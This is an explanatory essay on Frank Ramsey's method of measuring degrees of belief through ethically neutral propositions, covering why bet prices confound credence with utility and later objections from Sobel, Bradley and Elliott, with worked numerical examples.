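# Ramsey's Ethically Neutral Proposition and the Problem of Reading Probabilities from Choices between Bets

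## Why accepting a bet does not reveal a probability

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, and it treats belief as something that comes in degrees. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how to measure those degrees. An old method is to offer a person bets on an event and see what odds they accept. Ramsey thought this method fundamentally sound, but he saw that the odds a person accepts depend both on how likely they think the event is and on how much they care about the prizes. To separate the two, he began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how the person values any outcome. "Ethical" here refers to what is wanted or unwanted, not to morals.

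### Credence, utility and the price of a ticket

A *credence* is the strength of a person's belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. In an exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you have credence 0.8 in rain and can pay £0.70 for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Buying the bet gains you £0.30 if it rains and loses you £0.70 if it doesn't. The average of these results, weighted by your credences, is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70, a gain of £0.10, so you should buy if you care only about your net winnings and value every pound equally. At a price of £0.80, the average would be zero, so the break-even price in pounds equals your credence.

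The betting interpretation takes a person's credence in a proposition to be the highest price, in pounds, that they will pay for a bet that returns £1 if the proposition is true. Rabinowicz and Eriksson state it for stakes of any size. A bet is fair for someone who would either buy or sell it at the same price. If the ratio of price to stake is the same for all the fair bets on a proposition, that ratio is the person's credence in it.

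Reasoning backwards from a bet to a probability assumes that an extra pound is worth the same however much money one has. For most people, a hundred pounds matters less the richer they are. Decision theorists therefore give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the subject values it. The *expected utility* of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the subject's credence in that outcome. In the theory, the subject chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Ramsey adopted this as a "law of psychology" (quoted in Neth 2019, *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*) because belief cannot be measured without some such link to behaviour.

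Utilities have no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* makes the usual comparison with temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the zero is arbitrary, but the step from ten to twenty equals the step from twenty to thirty on any thermometer. Likewise, only ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful.

Suppose a subject has credence 0.70 in some event E, starts with nothing, and values money by its square root, so that $100 has utility 10. For him, a ticket that pays $100 if E happens and nothing otherwise has expected utility 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 0 = 7. A sure $49 also has utility 7, so $49 is his *certainty equivalent* for the ticket, the sure amount he values exactly as much as the bet. An observer who divided $49 by the $100 prize and took the result as the subject's credence would get 0.49. The observer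 would conclude that the subject thinks E slightly less likely than not, when he thinks it more than twice as likely to happen as not.

### Two subjects, one price

Collecting prices at other stakes would not expose the observer's error. Suppose a second subject values dollars one for one and has credence 0.49 in E. She also prices the $100 ticket at $49, since 0.49 × 100 = 49. For a ticket paying S dollars, the example subject has expected utility 0.70 × √S, and squaring that gives a price of 0.49 × S. The second subject's price is also 0.49 × S. Both would take $4.90 for a $10 ticket and $4,900 for a $10,000 ticket, so an observer could not tell from these prices which subject has which credence.

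The ratio of price to stake is constant for him, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson's definition requires, but it is still the wrong number. Their other requirement, that the subject would take either side of the same bet, offers some protection. At any fixed level of wealth, if each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, buying or selling a bet (or both) always lowers that person's expected utility, so no bet is strictly fair for them. The definition then gives no credence, which is better than a false one but doesn't measure anything.

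A quantity is *identified* when the observed choices, given stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. Prices for tickets on E do not identify credence, and these two people are not the only example. A subject with credence 0.79 whose utility is the cube root of dollars also pays about 49% of any stake. So does a risk-seeking subject with credence 0.24 whose utility is the square of dollars. For every credence strictly between 0 and 1, some power utility function produces the same prices.

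A ticket that pays $100 if E does *not* happen separates the original pair. The example subject has credence 0.30 in not-E, so the ticket has expected utility 3 for him and he prices it at $9. She has credence 0.51 in not-E and prices it at $51. They agreed on every earlier price, but he thinks E is more likely than not and she thinks it is less likely than not.

The example assumes that each subject's credences in E and not-E add up to 1, that both subjects maximise expected utility, and that each values a given prize equally whether or not E happens (*state-independent utility*). It also specifies the shape of each person's utility function, which a real observer would not know.

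The shape of a subject's utility curve affects the prices he sets. Suppose a third subject has credence 0.80 in E, and assigns utility 0 to nothing, 0.2 to $9, 0.8 to $49 and 1 to $100. He prices the ticket on E at $49 and the ticket on not-E at $9, as the example subject does. Any credence in E from roughly 0.64 to 0.84 fits these two prices, even if no extra dollar is ever worth more than the one before. The prices do establish that he has a higher credence in E than in not-E, since this is true of anyone who values the ticket on E above the ticket on not-E when both offer the same prizes, whatever the shape of his utility curve.

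That ordering depends on state-independent utility. Let E be a freezing winter, and suppose a subject needs money for heating, so any given sum is worth two and a third times as much to him if E happens as if it does not. Otherwise, he values money by its square root, and his credence in E is 0.50. He will quote $49 and $9, and he will match the example subject on every other money bet on E. His choices look like those of someone who expects a freezing winter, although he thinks it no more likely than not. More bets for money will not reveal this, so the observer has to assume state-independent utility or find prizes whose value does not depend on the weather.

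The remaining assumption is that the subject maximizes expected utility, and Neth gives an example in which this fails. Alice and Bob both value money one for one and believe that a certain coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, but Bob will pay only 10 cents, because bad outcomes weigh more with him than his credence alone would warrant. Neth describes Bob using the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which a subject passes the credence in the better prize through a personal "risk function" before multiplying by utility. Suppose a subject values money one for one, has credence 0.70 in E, and has a risk function that squares the credence. He will quote $49 for E and $9 for not-E, the same prices as the example subject, whose utility for money is curved. These two subjects have the same credence, but a different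 risk function would produce the same prices from a credence of 0.80.

### The product

The trouble has a simple general form. Suppose a subject must choose between a bet and a sure thing, and write u for utility. Expected utility favours the bet when

credence × u(win) + (1 − credence) × u(lose) > u(sure thing),

which, after subtracting u(lose) from both sides, becomes

credence × [u(win) − u(lose)] > u(sure thing) − u(lose).

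Credence enters the choice only as a multiplier on the difference in utility between winning and losing. An observer who watches the subject choose learns whether the product is large enough, and a high credence with a small difference can give the same product as a low credence with a large one. At the point of indifference the two sides are equal, so

credence = [u(sure thing) − u(lose)] / [u(win) − u(lose)].

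For the example subject this comes to (7 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 0.70, as it should. Neth presents this formula as Ramsey's method for measuring credence once the utilities are known. The difficulty is learning the utilities first. The usual way to find out how much someone values a prize is to see what risks they will take for it, but we can infer the value from those risks only if we already know their credences.

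The first problem Ramsey listed with money bets is the diminishing value of extra money, which lowers the example subject's price from $70 to $49. The second is that a person may be especially eager or reluctant to bet, because he enjoys or dislikes the excitement or for some other reason. This can produce the same prices. Suppose someone with credence 0.70 values dollars one for one but dislikes gambling enough to give up $21 to avoid it. He prices the $100 ticket on E at 70 − 21 = $49, and the one on not-E at 30 − 21 = $9. In this case a larger stake reduces the distortion, because a fixed distaste for betting matters less as the prize grows. He prices a $200 ticket on E at 140 − 21 = $119, while the example subject would price it at $98. Ramsey compared the problem to separating two forces that act together.

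Ramsey's last complaint is that offering someone a bet may change their opinion. A stranger who is keen to bet against E may know something the subject doesn't, so a subject who held credence 0.70 before the offer could reasonably hold 0.49 after it. The price would then accurately measure the new credence rather than the one the subject held before the offer. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which does not always work because the new charge rearranges the ones already there.

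A similar question arises for language models, which will report a probability when asked. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reported number need not be the quantity that governs the model's choices, and that assuming a particular utility for a model is hard to justify. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a direct answer. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability given in the same response, and the probabilities shifted once the prompt mentioned payoffs.

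The three classic proposals deal with the product in different ways. Ramsey first measures utility, using an ethically neutral proposition, and then divides it out. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, writing in the 1930s, uses money but makes the stakes so small relative to the subject's wealth that utility is very nearly linear in money. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage compares bets that offer the same two prizes on different events, much as in the comparison of tickets on E and not-E. The difference in utility between the prizes is then the same for both bets, so only a difference in credence can decide the choice.

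## Ramsey's method: find an event of no concern, then measure value, then belief

To infer a subject's credences from choices, an observer must know the subject's utilities, but the usual way of finding utilities already relies on credences. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, avoided this circularity by noting that an observer can recognise a credence of one half without knowing how much the subject values anything. He used events with that credence to measure utilities, and then used the utilities to measure every other credence. He called utility "value" and credence "degree of belief". He set out the method in one section of the essay, often without giving his reasons.

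### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey first proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring belief by the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people hold many of their firmest beliefs with hardly any feeling. A belief need not lead to any action, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would kill anyone who did. Ramsey rarely thought about the earth being round, but his belief that it is would guide him whenever it mattered.

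Ramsey thought that when we seem to judge by introspection how strongly we believe something, we are often really judging how we would act. Even if we could introspect the strength of a belief, he saw no way to convert it into a probability. The only units for feelings are just noticeable differences, and he saw no reason to suppose that the step from a belief of 1/3 to one of 1/2 contains as many of these as the step from 2/3 to 5/6. By contrast, a belief of 1/3 has a clear connection with a bet at odds of 2 to 1.

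Ramsey compared belief with electric current. Physicists had found that a wire joining zinc and copper plates in acid deflects a nearby magnetic needle, and they described the wire as carrying more or less current according to how far the needle moved. They could only guess what the current was, but they could measure its effects. James Clerk Maxwell, whose nineteenth-century treatise on electricity dealt with current in this way, regarded it as an unknown cause and wanted a theory of the current itself. In *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (2006) used the comparison against Ramsey, arguing that someone who knows only the effects of beliefs is likewise left with an unknown cause. This is a fair objection to Ramsey's account of what belief is, but a weaker objection to his method of measurement, since physicists measured current successfully long before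 they knew what carried it.

### A psychology Ramsey knew to be false

To infer beliefs from actions, Ramsey needed a theory of how beliefs produce actions. He used the theory that people act in the way they think most likely to bring about what they want, whether that is their own pleasure, someone else's, or anything else. He said psychologists had universally discarded it. He claimed only that it comes close to the truth in the cases that concerned him, particularly in "our self-conscious or professional life", and that people could still use it profitably while knowing it to be false, as they do with Newtonian mechanics.

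Elliott (2017) narrows the claim further in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, proposing that Ramsey needs the theory to hold only for preferences that a person reaches after conscious thought, while sober and not in distress. Ramsey later moved away from psychology. In a postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey (1929) treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility.

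Ramsey illustrates the expected-utility rule with a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right. He sets off along it and sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. How far he will walk to ask depends on how tiresome the detour is, how much worse it would be to end up in the wrong place, and how sure he is of his road. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 10 to him and the wrong place 0, and that he would just be willing to make a detour that costs him 3. If he asks, he ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If he doesn't, he can expect his credence times 10. At the limit of his patience these are equal, so his credence is 0.70. In general,

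credence = 1 − (cost of the longest detour he would make) / (value of the right place − value of the wrong place).

The calculation treats the traveller's values as known numbers that he can add and subtract. Ramsey used that assumption to explain the idea and then dropped it. The rest of his method shows how to measure those values.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose that an experimenter had "the power of the Almighty", in Ramsey's phrase, and could offer a subject any possible course of the world. The subject's choices would show how they rank these possible worlds, but not how much more they value one than another. Someone who prefers $100 to $25 and $25 to nothing may care more about the difference between $100 and $25 or the difference between $25 and nothing.

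Ramsey therefore adds conditional options, such as world A if p is true and world B if p is false, where p is a proposition the subject is unsure of. Choosing among these options requires the subject to weigh one prospect against another, so the choices give information about the distances in value between worlds.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that a subject who believed in these offers would no longer have the beliefs the experimenter set out to measure. You would have to change many of your beliefs to accept that someone can bring sunshine if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. Ramsey had made the same complaint against money bets. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, replies that the experimenter can ask which of two possibilities the subject would prefer to be true, without pretending to control either. This answers the objection, but the subject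 must now introspect her preferences, so the method no longer rests only on observed behaviour. She still doesn't have to report how strongly she believes anything, which is the kind of introspection that Ramsey distrusted.

### Finding a credence of one half

The condition of a bet may itself matter to the subject, which distorts comparisons between bets. Suppose the subject who needs money for heating has a credence of 0.30 in a freezing winter, and any sum is worth 7/3 times as much to him in a freezing winter as in a mild one. He can choose between $100 if the winter is freezing and $100 if it is not. If $100 has a utility of 10 for him in a mild winter, the first bet has expected utility 0.30 × (7/3) × 10 = 7 and the second 0.70 × 10 = 7. He is therefore indifferent, and if we assumed the money was worth the same to him in either winter, we would wrongly infer that his credence was 0.50.

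To exclude such cases, Ramsey requires an *ethically neutral proposition*. An atomic proposition is ethically neutral if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always of equal value to the subject. A compound proposition is neutral if all the atomic propositions in it are neutral. The term "atomic" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's early theory, in which every proposition is a logical combination of simple, mutually independent ones. Ramsey thought that an equivalent definition was probably possible in other theories, and Elliott gives one without atomic propositions, on which p is neutral if adding p or not-p to an outcome never changes how much the subject values that outcome. The proposition that a particular coin lands heads seems a good candidate for most people, though philosophers have questioned whether any proposition strictly meets the definition.

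Ramsey can now define a credence of one half. Let p be neutral, and let A and B be two prizes that the subject does not value equally. Offer a choice between

- A if p is true, B if p is false;
- B if p is true, A if p is false.

If the subject has no preference between them, his credence in p is one half. Ramsey glosses this *swap test* as indifference between betting one way and betting the other for the same stakes. To see why it works, write c for the credence in p. Indifference means that

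c × u(A) + (1 − c) × u(B) = c × u(B) + (1 − c) × u(A),

and collecting the terms on one side gives

(2c − 1) × [u(A) − u(B)] = 0.

The subject does not value A and B equally, so the second factor is not zero. The first factor must therefore be zero, which gives c = 1/2. The observer needs to know that the utilities of A and B differ, but not by how much.

If the example subject believes a coin is fair, a bet that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $100 on tails both have expected utility 5 for him, so he doesn't mind which he gets. A bet that pays $100 on E has expected utility 7 and one that pays $100 on not-E has 3, so E fails the test.

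Ramsey describes the prizes A and B as complete possible worlds. But a complete world settles whether p is true, and nobody can offer a world in which p is false on condition that p is true, so in a footnote he asks that A and B leave p open. He also assumes, "by an axiom", that a subject who is indifferent between the two bets for one pair of unequal prizes is indifferent for every pair. Elliott points out that this axiom is not in Ramsey's list and does not seem to follow from the axioms that are.

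### Equal steps in value

With a neutral proposition of credence one half, which I will stand in for with a fair coin, Ramsey can define what it means for two differences in value to be equal. Take four outcomes, A, B, C and D, and offer a choice between

- A if heads, D if tails;
- B if heads, C if tails.

If the subject is indifferent, then

½ u(A) + ½ u(D) = ½ u(B) + ½ u(C).

Every term carries the same factor of one half, so we can multiply it away and rearrange:

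u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

The credence has cancelled out, leaving a statement about utility alone. With any other credence, the heads prizes and the tails prizes would have different weights, which would stay in the equation.

For the example subject, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is as good as a coin flip between $36 and $16, because 10 + 0 = 6 + 4. An observer who doesn't know that the subject values money by its square root can still conclude from this that the step from $36 to $100 is worth as much to the subject as the step from nothing to $16.

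### The eight axioms

Ramsey then lists the conditions under which this procedure yields a consistent scale. In plain words:

1. There is at least one ethically neutral proposition in which the subject has credence one half.
2. Any two such propositions are interchangeable. If the subject is indifferent between two bets on one fair coin, he is indifferent between the same bets on another. Ramsey adds that if the step from B to A equals the step from D to C, then A is better than B exactly when C is better than D.
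3. If one option is as good as another, and that one is as good as a third, the first is as good as the third.
4. If one step in value equals another, and that one equals a third, the first equals the third.
5. For any outcome and any step in value, exactly one value lies that step away from the outcome in the given direction.
6. Between any two values, exactly one lies halfway.
7. "Any progression has a limit." Ramsey wrote nothing more, and Elliott calls his intention something of a mystery. One guess is that for every bet there is some outcome that the subject values exactly as much.
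8. The "axiom of Archimedes", which Ramsey only names. Its usual purpose is to exclude outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others, so that enough small steps in value always add up to more than any large one.

Suppes notes that these axioms are about utility, and that Ramsey defines credence without adding any more. Some of them are strong assumptions. If the example subject compares only prizes from nothing to $100, the fifth axiom is false of him, because it requires an outcome as far below winning nothing as $100 is above it. It then requires another outcome as far below that one, and so on, so there can be no worst or best outcome. Elliott observes that the halfway axiom also implies infinitely many outcomes.

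Ramsey stated without proof that the axioms let us match values with real numbers so that equal steps in value correspond to equal differences between the numbers. He declined to work out the mathematics in detail, comparing it to calculating to seven decimal places a result that is valid only to two. Bradley reconstructs the proof and finds in it the German mathematician Otto Hölder's theory of measurement, which he thinks Ramsey would have known. Suppes thinks this less likely.

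Bradley also argues that we should read the axioms as conditions for measurement rather than as demands of reason. Someone who doubted expected utility would have little reason to accept that equality of steps must carry over from one pair to the next, since the definition of a step depends on that theory. But if a subject's preferences satisfy the axioms, an observer can build the scale.

### From a price of $49 to a credence of 0.70

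The halfway axiom provides the practical method. When B and C in the definition of equal steps are the same outcome, the subject compares a coin flip between two prizes with a sure prize. If he is indifferent, the sure prize's utility is halfway between those of the other two. I will call this sure prize the *midpoint prize*.

We can assign utility 0 to nothing and utility 1 to $100, since the choice of zero and unit is free. The example subject says that a sure $25 is as good as a coin flip between nothing and $100, so $25 has utility 0.5. Halving the intervals in the same way gives the utilities of other sums. He has already put a price of $49 on the ticket that pays $100 if E happens, and we can now find the utility of $49 on this scale.

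| Coin flip between | Midpoint prize | Its utility | Credence in E lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $100 | $25 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| $25 and $100 | $56.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| $25 and $56.25 | $39.06 | 0.625 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| $39.06 and $56.25 | $47.27 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

The ticket's two prizes have utilities 1 and 0, so its expected utility equals the subject's credence in E. The ticket has the same utility as $49, which is between $47.27 and $56.25, so the credence is between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each further question halves the interval, and seven questions in all determine the credence to within 0.01. The observer never needs to know that the subject's utility is a square-root function of money.

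The first coin question distinguishes the example subject from the woman with credence 0.49 in E, whose prices for tickets on E all matched his. She values dollars one for one, so her midpoint between nothing and $100 is $50. Her price of $49 for the ticket is just below that midpoint, so her credence is just below one half. The halving also distinguishes the example subject from the man with credence 0.80, whose prices for E and not-E both matched the example subject's, because it converges on 0.8, the utility of $49 for that man.

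Ramsey's general definition covers any prizes. If a sure outcome A is as good as a bet that gives B if p is true and C if p is false, then

credence in p = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)].

This is the ratio that the previous section reached by rearranging expected utility, but now the observer knows the utilities. Ramsey adds that the ratio must be the same for all outcomes that fit the description. It is for the example subject, who prices a $64 ticket on E at $31.36, which gives 5.6 / 8 = 0.70. For a bet that pays $100 if E happens and $9 if it does not, his price is $62.41, which gives (7.9 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 0.70.

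The proposition p no longer has to be neutral. Ramsey requires only that p be true in B and false in C. For the subject who needs heating money, B would be a freezing winter with $100, and C a mild winter with nothing. The observer uses the coin to measure how much the subject values each situation as a whole, so the utility of B includes the extra value of money in the cold. The ratio then gives his true credence. An experimenter cannot bring about a freezing winter, so in practice the observer would have to ask the subject which situation he would prefer.

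This step also assumes that, for any value, there is a world of that value in which p is true and another in which p is false. Bradley shows that this is inconsistent with Ramsey's framework of complete worlds. He replaces it with the principle that, for any two propositions P and Q, some third proposition can be added to P to make a combination exactly as good as Q. For example, however bad a freezing winter may be, some circumstances would make up for it.

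### Conditional credence and the laws of probability

Ramsey also defines credence in p *given q*, using a bet on p that stands only if q is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* gives the example of a pile of cards that contains three kings, two red and one black. If you are about to pick a card, your credence that it is red given that it is a king is 2/3. Suppose the example subject is about to pick a card and is offered $81 for a red king and nothing for a black one. He values $81 at 9 and $36 at 6, so he values this offer as much as $36 for any king, since 2/3 × 9 = 6. We can therefore recover his credence of 2/3 from the ratio 6/9. If he picks any other card, both offers leave him in the same position, so this possibility doesn't affect the comparison.

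Ramsey warns that the subject's credence in p given q is not the credence he would have in p if he came to know q. For example, if the subject picks a king and looks at it, he will also see what colour it is.

Ramsey derives the basic laws of probability from these definitions. One law is that credence in p and credence in not-p add up to 1. If A is as good as B-if-p and C-if-not-p, then credence in p is [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)] and credence in not-p is [u(B) − u(A)] / [u(B) − u(C)], and the two numerators add up to the denominator. The same reasoning shows that credence in p given q and credence in not-p given q add up to 1.

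The multiplication law holds that credence in "p and q" equals credence in p times credence in q given p. Suppose credence in p is 0.80, credence in q given p is 0.50, and prizes are in units of the subject's own utility. An outcome worth 8 is as good as a bet that gives 10 if p is true and 0 if not. If p is true, that 10 is as good as a bet that gives 20 if q is also true and 0 if not. If the second bet replaces the first bet's prize, the result is a bet that gives 20 if p and q are both true and 0 otherwise, and it is still as good as the sure 8. So credence in "p and q" is 8/20, or 0.40, which is 0.80 × 0.50. Ramsey's proof has the same structure, with letters in place of numbers. The law implies that credence in "p and q" plus credence in "p and not-q" equals credence in p.

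The expected-utility rule gives not-p the weight 1 − c from the start, and the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry point out that Ramsey's definition of credence therefore presupposes the law that he derives from it. His definition of conditional credence presupposes the multiplication law in the same way. Bradley adds that Ramsey says little in defence of the rule, which weakens Ramsey's claim to have shown that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief. The derivation still shows that anyone the method can measure has credences that obey the laws.

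Ramsey separately remarks that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, his choices will depend on the exact form in which the options are offered, and "a cunning better" could make a book against him, meaning a set of bets on which he loses whatever happens. Ramsey does not prove this, but a simple case illustrates it. Suppose someone has credence 0.70 in E and 0.50 in not-E, and that each of two tickets is worth 100 units of utility to him, one if E happens and the other if it does not. He will give up 70 units for the first ticket and 50 for the second. Exactly one ticket wins, so he gives up 120 units to receive 100.

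Ramsey measures the stakes in "ultimate values", not in money. The example subject's dollar prices for tickets on E and not-E add up to $58, though the pair is certain to pay $100. This breaks no law of probability, because on his own scale the tickets are worth 7 and 3, which add up to the 10 that $100 is worth. Nor could anyone exploit him by buying both tickets from him for $58, because if he held both he would have $100 for certain and would not sell the first for $49.

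### When the notion of a credence fails

Ramsey attaches a consistency axiom to each definition. The swap test must give the same result for every pair of prizes, and which steps in value are equal must not depend on which fair coin is used. The ratios that define credence and conditional credence must not depend on the outcomes used to find them. To the extent that one of these axioms is false, he writes, "the notion of the corresponding degree of belief becomes invalid". He compares this to simultaneity in physics after Einstein. People had assumed that all proper ways of measuring a time interval would agree. They do not, so the interval has no exact meaning until someone specifies how to measure it.

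So if a subject fails the checks, the observer should not conclude that he has a credence that is merely hard to find. The subject with the risk function values money one for one but squares his credence of 0.70 in E, so he quotes the same prices as the example subject. He also gives $25 as the midpoint between nothing and $100, because he gives the better prize a weight of 0.25. But his midpoint between $25 and $100 is $43.75, and if the observer keeps halving, $49 falls between 0.8125 and 0.875 on the scale, well above his credence of 0.70.

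This man's midpoint between nothing and $25 is $6.25, so $6.25 should have utility 0.25 and $43.75 utility 0.75. His midpoint between those two amounts should then be $25 again, as it is for the example subject, whose own quarter points are $6.25 and $56.25. When asked, he says $15.63. No assignment of utilities fits his answers, so by Ramsey's standard the number that the procedure produced is not a degree of belief.

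The checks would not expose the man with credence 0.30 in a freezing winter. Money is worth more to him in the cold, and multiplying its worth in each kind of winter by his credence in that winter gives the two equal weight. He therefore chooses among money bets on the weather as someone with credence one half would. An observer who assumed that a freezing winter was a neutral proposition with credence one half would find his choices consistent. To discover the mistake, the observer would have to ask whether he would rather have $100 in a freezing winter or a mild one, which is to ask whether the proposition is neutral.

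## Whether any proposition is ethically neutral, and what happens if none is

If no ethically neutral proposition with credence one half exists, Ramsey's method has no starting point. Philosophers have objected to each definition of neutrality, and some have looked for a way to do without the notion.

### Definitions that almost nothing satisfies

Ramsey's own definition makes sense only if two worlds can differ in a single atomic proposition and in nothing else. Wittgenstein's early theory guaranteed that they could, but few philosophers now accept it. Without that theory, it is unclear which changes to include when we imagine a world that differs "only" in how a coin landed. If the coin had landed tails instead of heads, the light it reflected and the memories of anyone watching would have been different too.

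The definition also has the odd result, as Elliott notes, that one proposition can be neutral when a logically equivalent one is not. Suppose "the coin lands heads" is neutral for a mother whose child is ill. "The coin lands heads, and the child either recovers or does not" is true in exactly the same circumstances, but it is not neutral because it contains a proposition she cares about.

Jordan Howard Sobel (1998), in *Ramsey's Foundations Extended to Desirabilities*, argued that almost nothing is neutral for anyone. His example was the proposition that Dan Quayle, the former American vice president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel did not care about Quayle's hair, but in some possible worlds he has bet money on it, and there he would care a good deal. We can imagine a bet on any proposition, so he concluded that no atomic proposition is neutral for any of us.

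Elliott answers that Sobel's worlds differ in too many ways. Ramsey compares worlds that match in every atomic proposition except one, so the payments from any bet must also match. If Sobel collects $100 in a world where the number of hairs is even, Ramsey compares it with a world where the number is odd and Sobel still collects $100. This answers Sobel on Ramsey's terms. But it relies on atomism to hold the payment fixed while changing the fact that the payment depends on, so it doesn't help anyone who rejects atomism.

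Bradley defines ethical neutrality without using atomic propositions. A proposition p is neutral if, for every proposition Q that is compatible with both p and not-p, the subject values Q, "Q and p" and "Q and not-p" equally. He concedes that no proposition is neutral towards every *prospect*, since anyone who will get $100 if a coin lands heads would prefer heads. But he treats such conditional prospects as different in kind from propositions, and thinks it is enough if p makes no difference to the value of other propositions.

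Elliott shows that the same difficulty arises for propositions. Let p be "the coin lands heads", and let Q be "the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins". Q is an ordinary proposition compatible with both heads and tails. If Q is true and the coin lands heads, I receive $100,000. If Q is true and it lands tails, I get kicked. Almost nobody values these outcomes equally, so the coin toss is not neutral. The same construction works for any proposition that could be true or false. We also cannot call a coin toss approximately neutral, because any proposition has countless compounds like Q, and the differences in value can be very large.

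The previous section's refinement of Ramsey's definition considers only the outcomes that serve as prizes. The compound about the $100,000 and the kick is not a prize, so it no longer counts against the coin's ethical neutrality. Elliott agrees that the objection fails if the outcomes are highly specific, as Ramsey's are.

He still finds no good reason to believe that neutral propositions exist. Ramsey left it vague what the outcomes are. If they are complete worlds, each one settles how the coin lands. None is then compatible with both heads and tails, so the coin counts as neutral only because there is no outcome to test it on. Even if we stipulate outcomes that leave the coin open, it would be a further fact about a particular subject that they didn't care how it landed, whichever outcome they got. Neither rationality nor maximizing expected utility requires this indifference.

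Elliott asks whether we should suppose that people for whom no proposition is ethically neutral have no credences. Such people pose a serious problem if Ramsey's procedure defines credence. The problem is less serious if the procedure only measures credences, since it could then fail for some people who have them.

Sobel suggested a weaker axiom, that for any four worlds there is some proposition with credence one half that is neutral with respect to those four. This would be enough, because Ramsey's comparison of two steps in value never involves more than four outcomes. Sobel's definition of this relative neutrality also uses atomic propositions, but we can avoid them by working out what the swap test requires.

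### Which departures do harm

Suppose p may affect how much the subject values a prize. Write u(A, p) for the utility of prize A when p is true, and u(A, not-p) for its utility when p is false. Let c be the subject's credence in p. If he is indifferent between the two bets in the swap test, then

c × u(A, p) + (1 − c) × u(B, not-p) = c × u(B, p) + (1 − c) × u(A, not-p),

which we can rearrange as

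c × [u(A, p) − u(B, p)] = (1 − c) × [u(A, not-p) − u(B, not-p)].

The brackets contain the difference in utility between the two prizes, first when p is true and then when it is false. If these differences are equal, c must be one half. The subject may therefore care a great deal about p, as long as he cares equally about it whichever prize he gets.

Suppose the example subject likes to see a coin land heads, and that this is worth 2 units of utility to him whatever he wins. He believes the coin is fair. A bet that pays $100 on heads has expected utility 0.5 × (10 + 2) + 0.5 × 0 = 6. A bet that pays $100 on tails has expected utility 0.5 × (0 + 2) + 0.5 × 10 = 6. He is indifferent between the bets, and the observer correctly infers a credence of one half. The inference is correct even though the proposition that the coin lands heads isn't ethically neutral for him, because his liking for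 heads adds the same amount to the expected utility of both bets.

If heads instead makes every prize worth 1.5 times as much to him, the test gives the wrong answer. Indifference now requires

c × 1.5 = 1 − c,

so c = 0.40. With that credence, $100 on heads has expected utility 0.40 × 15 = 6, and $100 on tails has 0.60 × 10 = 6. The observer records a credence of one half in a coin that the subject thinks is biased towards tails. In general, if heads multiplies the value of prizes by k, a credence of 1/(1 + k) passes as one half. The man who needed heating money in a freezing winter had k = 7/3, which is why his credence of 0.30 passed.

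Using several pairs of prizes exposes some departures from neutrality. Suppose the subject thinks the coin is fair, and heads raises the value of $100 from 10 units to 12 but doesn't change the value of smaller sums. He prefers a bet that pays $100 on heads, worth 6, to one that pays $100 on tails, worth 5. But he is indifferent between $25 on heads and $25 on tails, so the two pairs give conflicting results, which Ramsey's axioms forbid. The test gives indifference with every pair only if p changes the difference in value between any two prizes by the same factor. In that case, p multiplies all the utilities by one number and perhaps adds another. The added number doesn't affect the test, but the multiplier makes it assign p the wrong credence, and no bet on p for these prizes will reveal the error.

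A constant multiplier makes the observer misread only the subject's credence in the coin itself. The subject with credence 0.40 in heads gives a prize on heads the weight 0.40 × 1.5 = 0.60, and a prize on tails also has the weight 0.60. These equal weights cancel when the observer uses the coin to compare steps in value. The subject gives $25 as the midpoint prize between nothing and $100, exactly as he would with a fair coin that he didn't care about. The observer therefore gets the right utilities, and would go on to find the right credence in an unrelated event.

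### Elliott's theorem: different prizes of equal value

Ramsey needed neutral propositions because the swap test offers the same prize A in two bets, once on p and once on not-p. Elliott proposes using two different prizes that the subject values equally, one that includes p being true and one that includes p being false.

Take the subject who has credence 0.40 in heads and for whom heads makes money worth 1.5 times as much. Ask him what sum, if the coin lands heads, would be as good as $100 if it lands tails. He says $44.44, since 1.5 × √44.44 = 10. Winning nothing has utility 0 for him in either case. Now offer him a choice between

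- $44.44 if heads, nothing if tails;
- $100 if tails, nothing if heads.

The first bet has expected utility 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the second has 0.60 × 10 = 6. He prefers the second, which shows that he thinks tails is more likely. If he thought the coin was fair, both bets would be worth 5 and he would be indifferent. The adjusted prizes remove the effect of caring about the coin, and the observer did not need to know his credence to adjust them.

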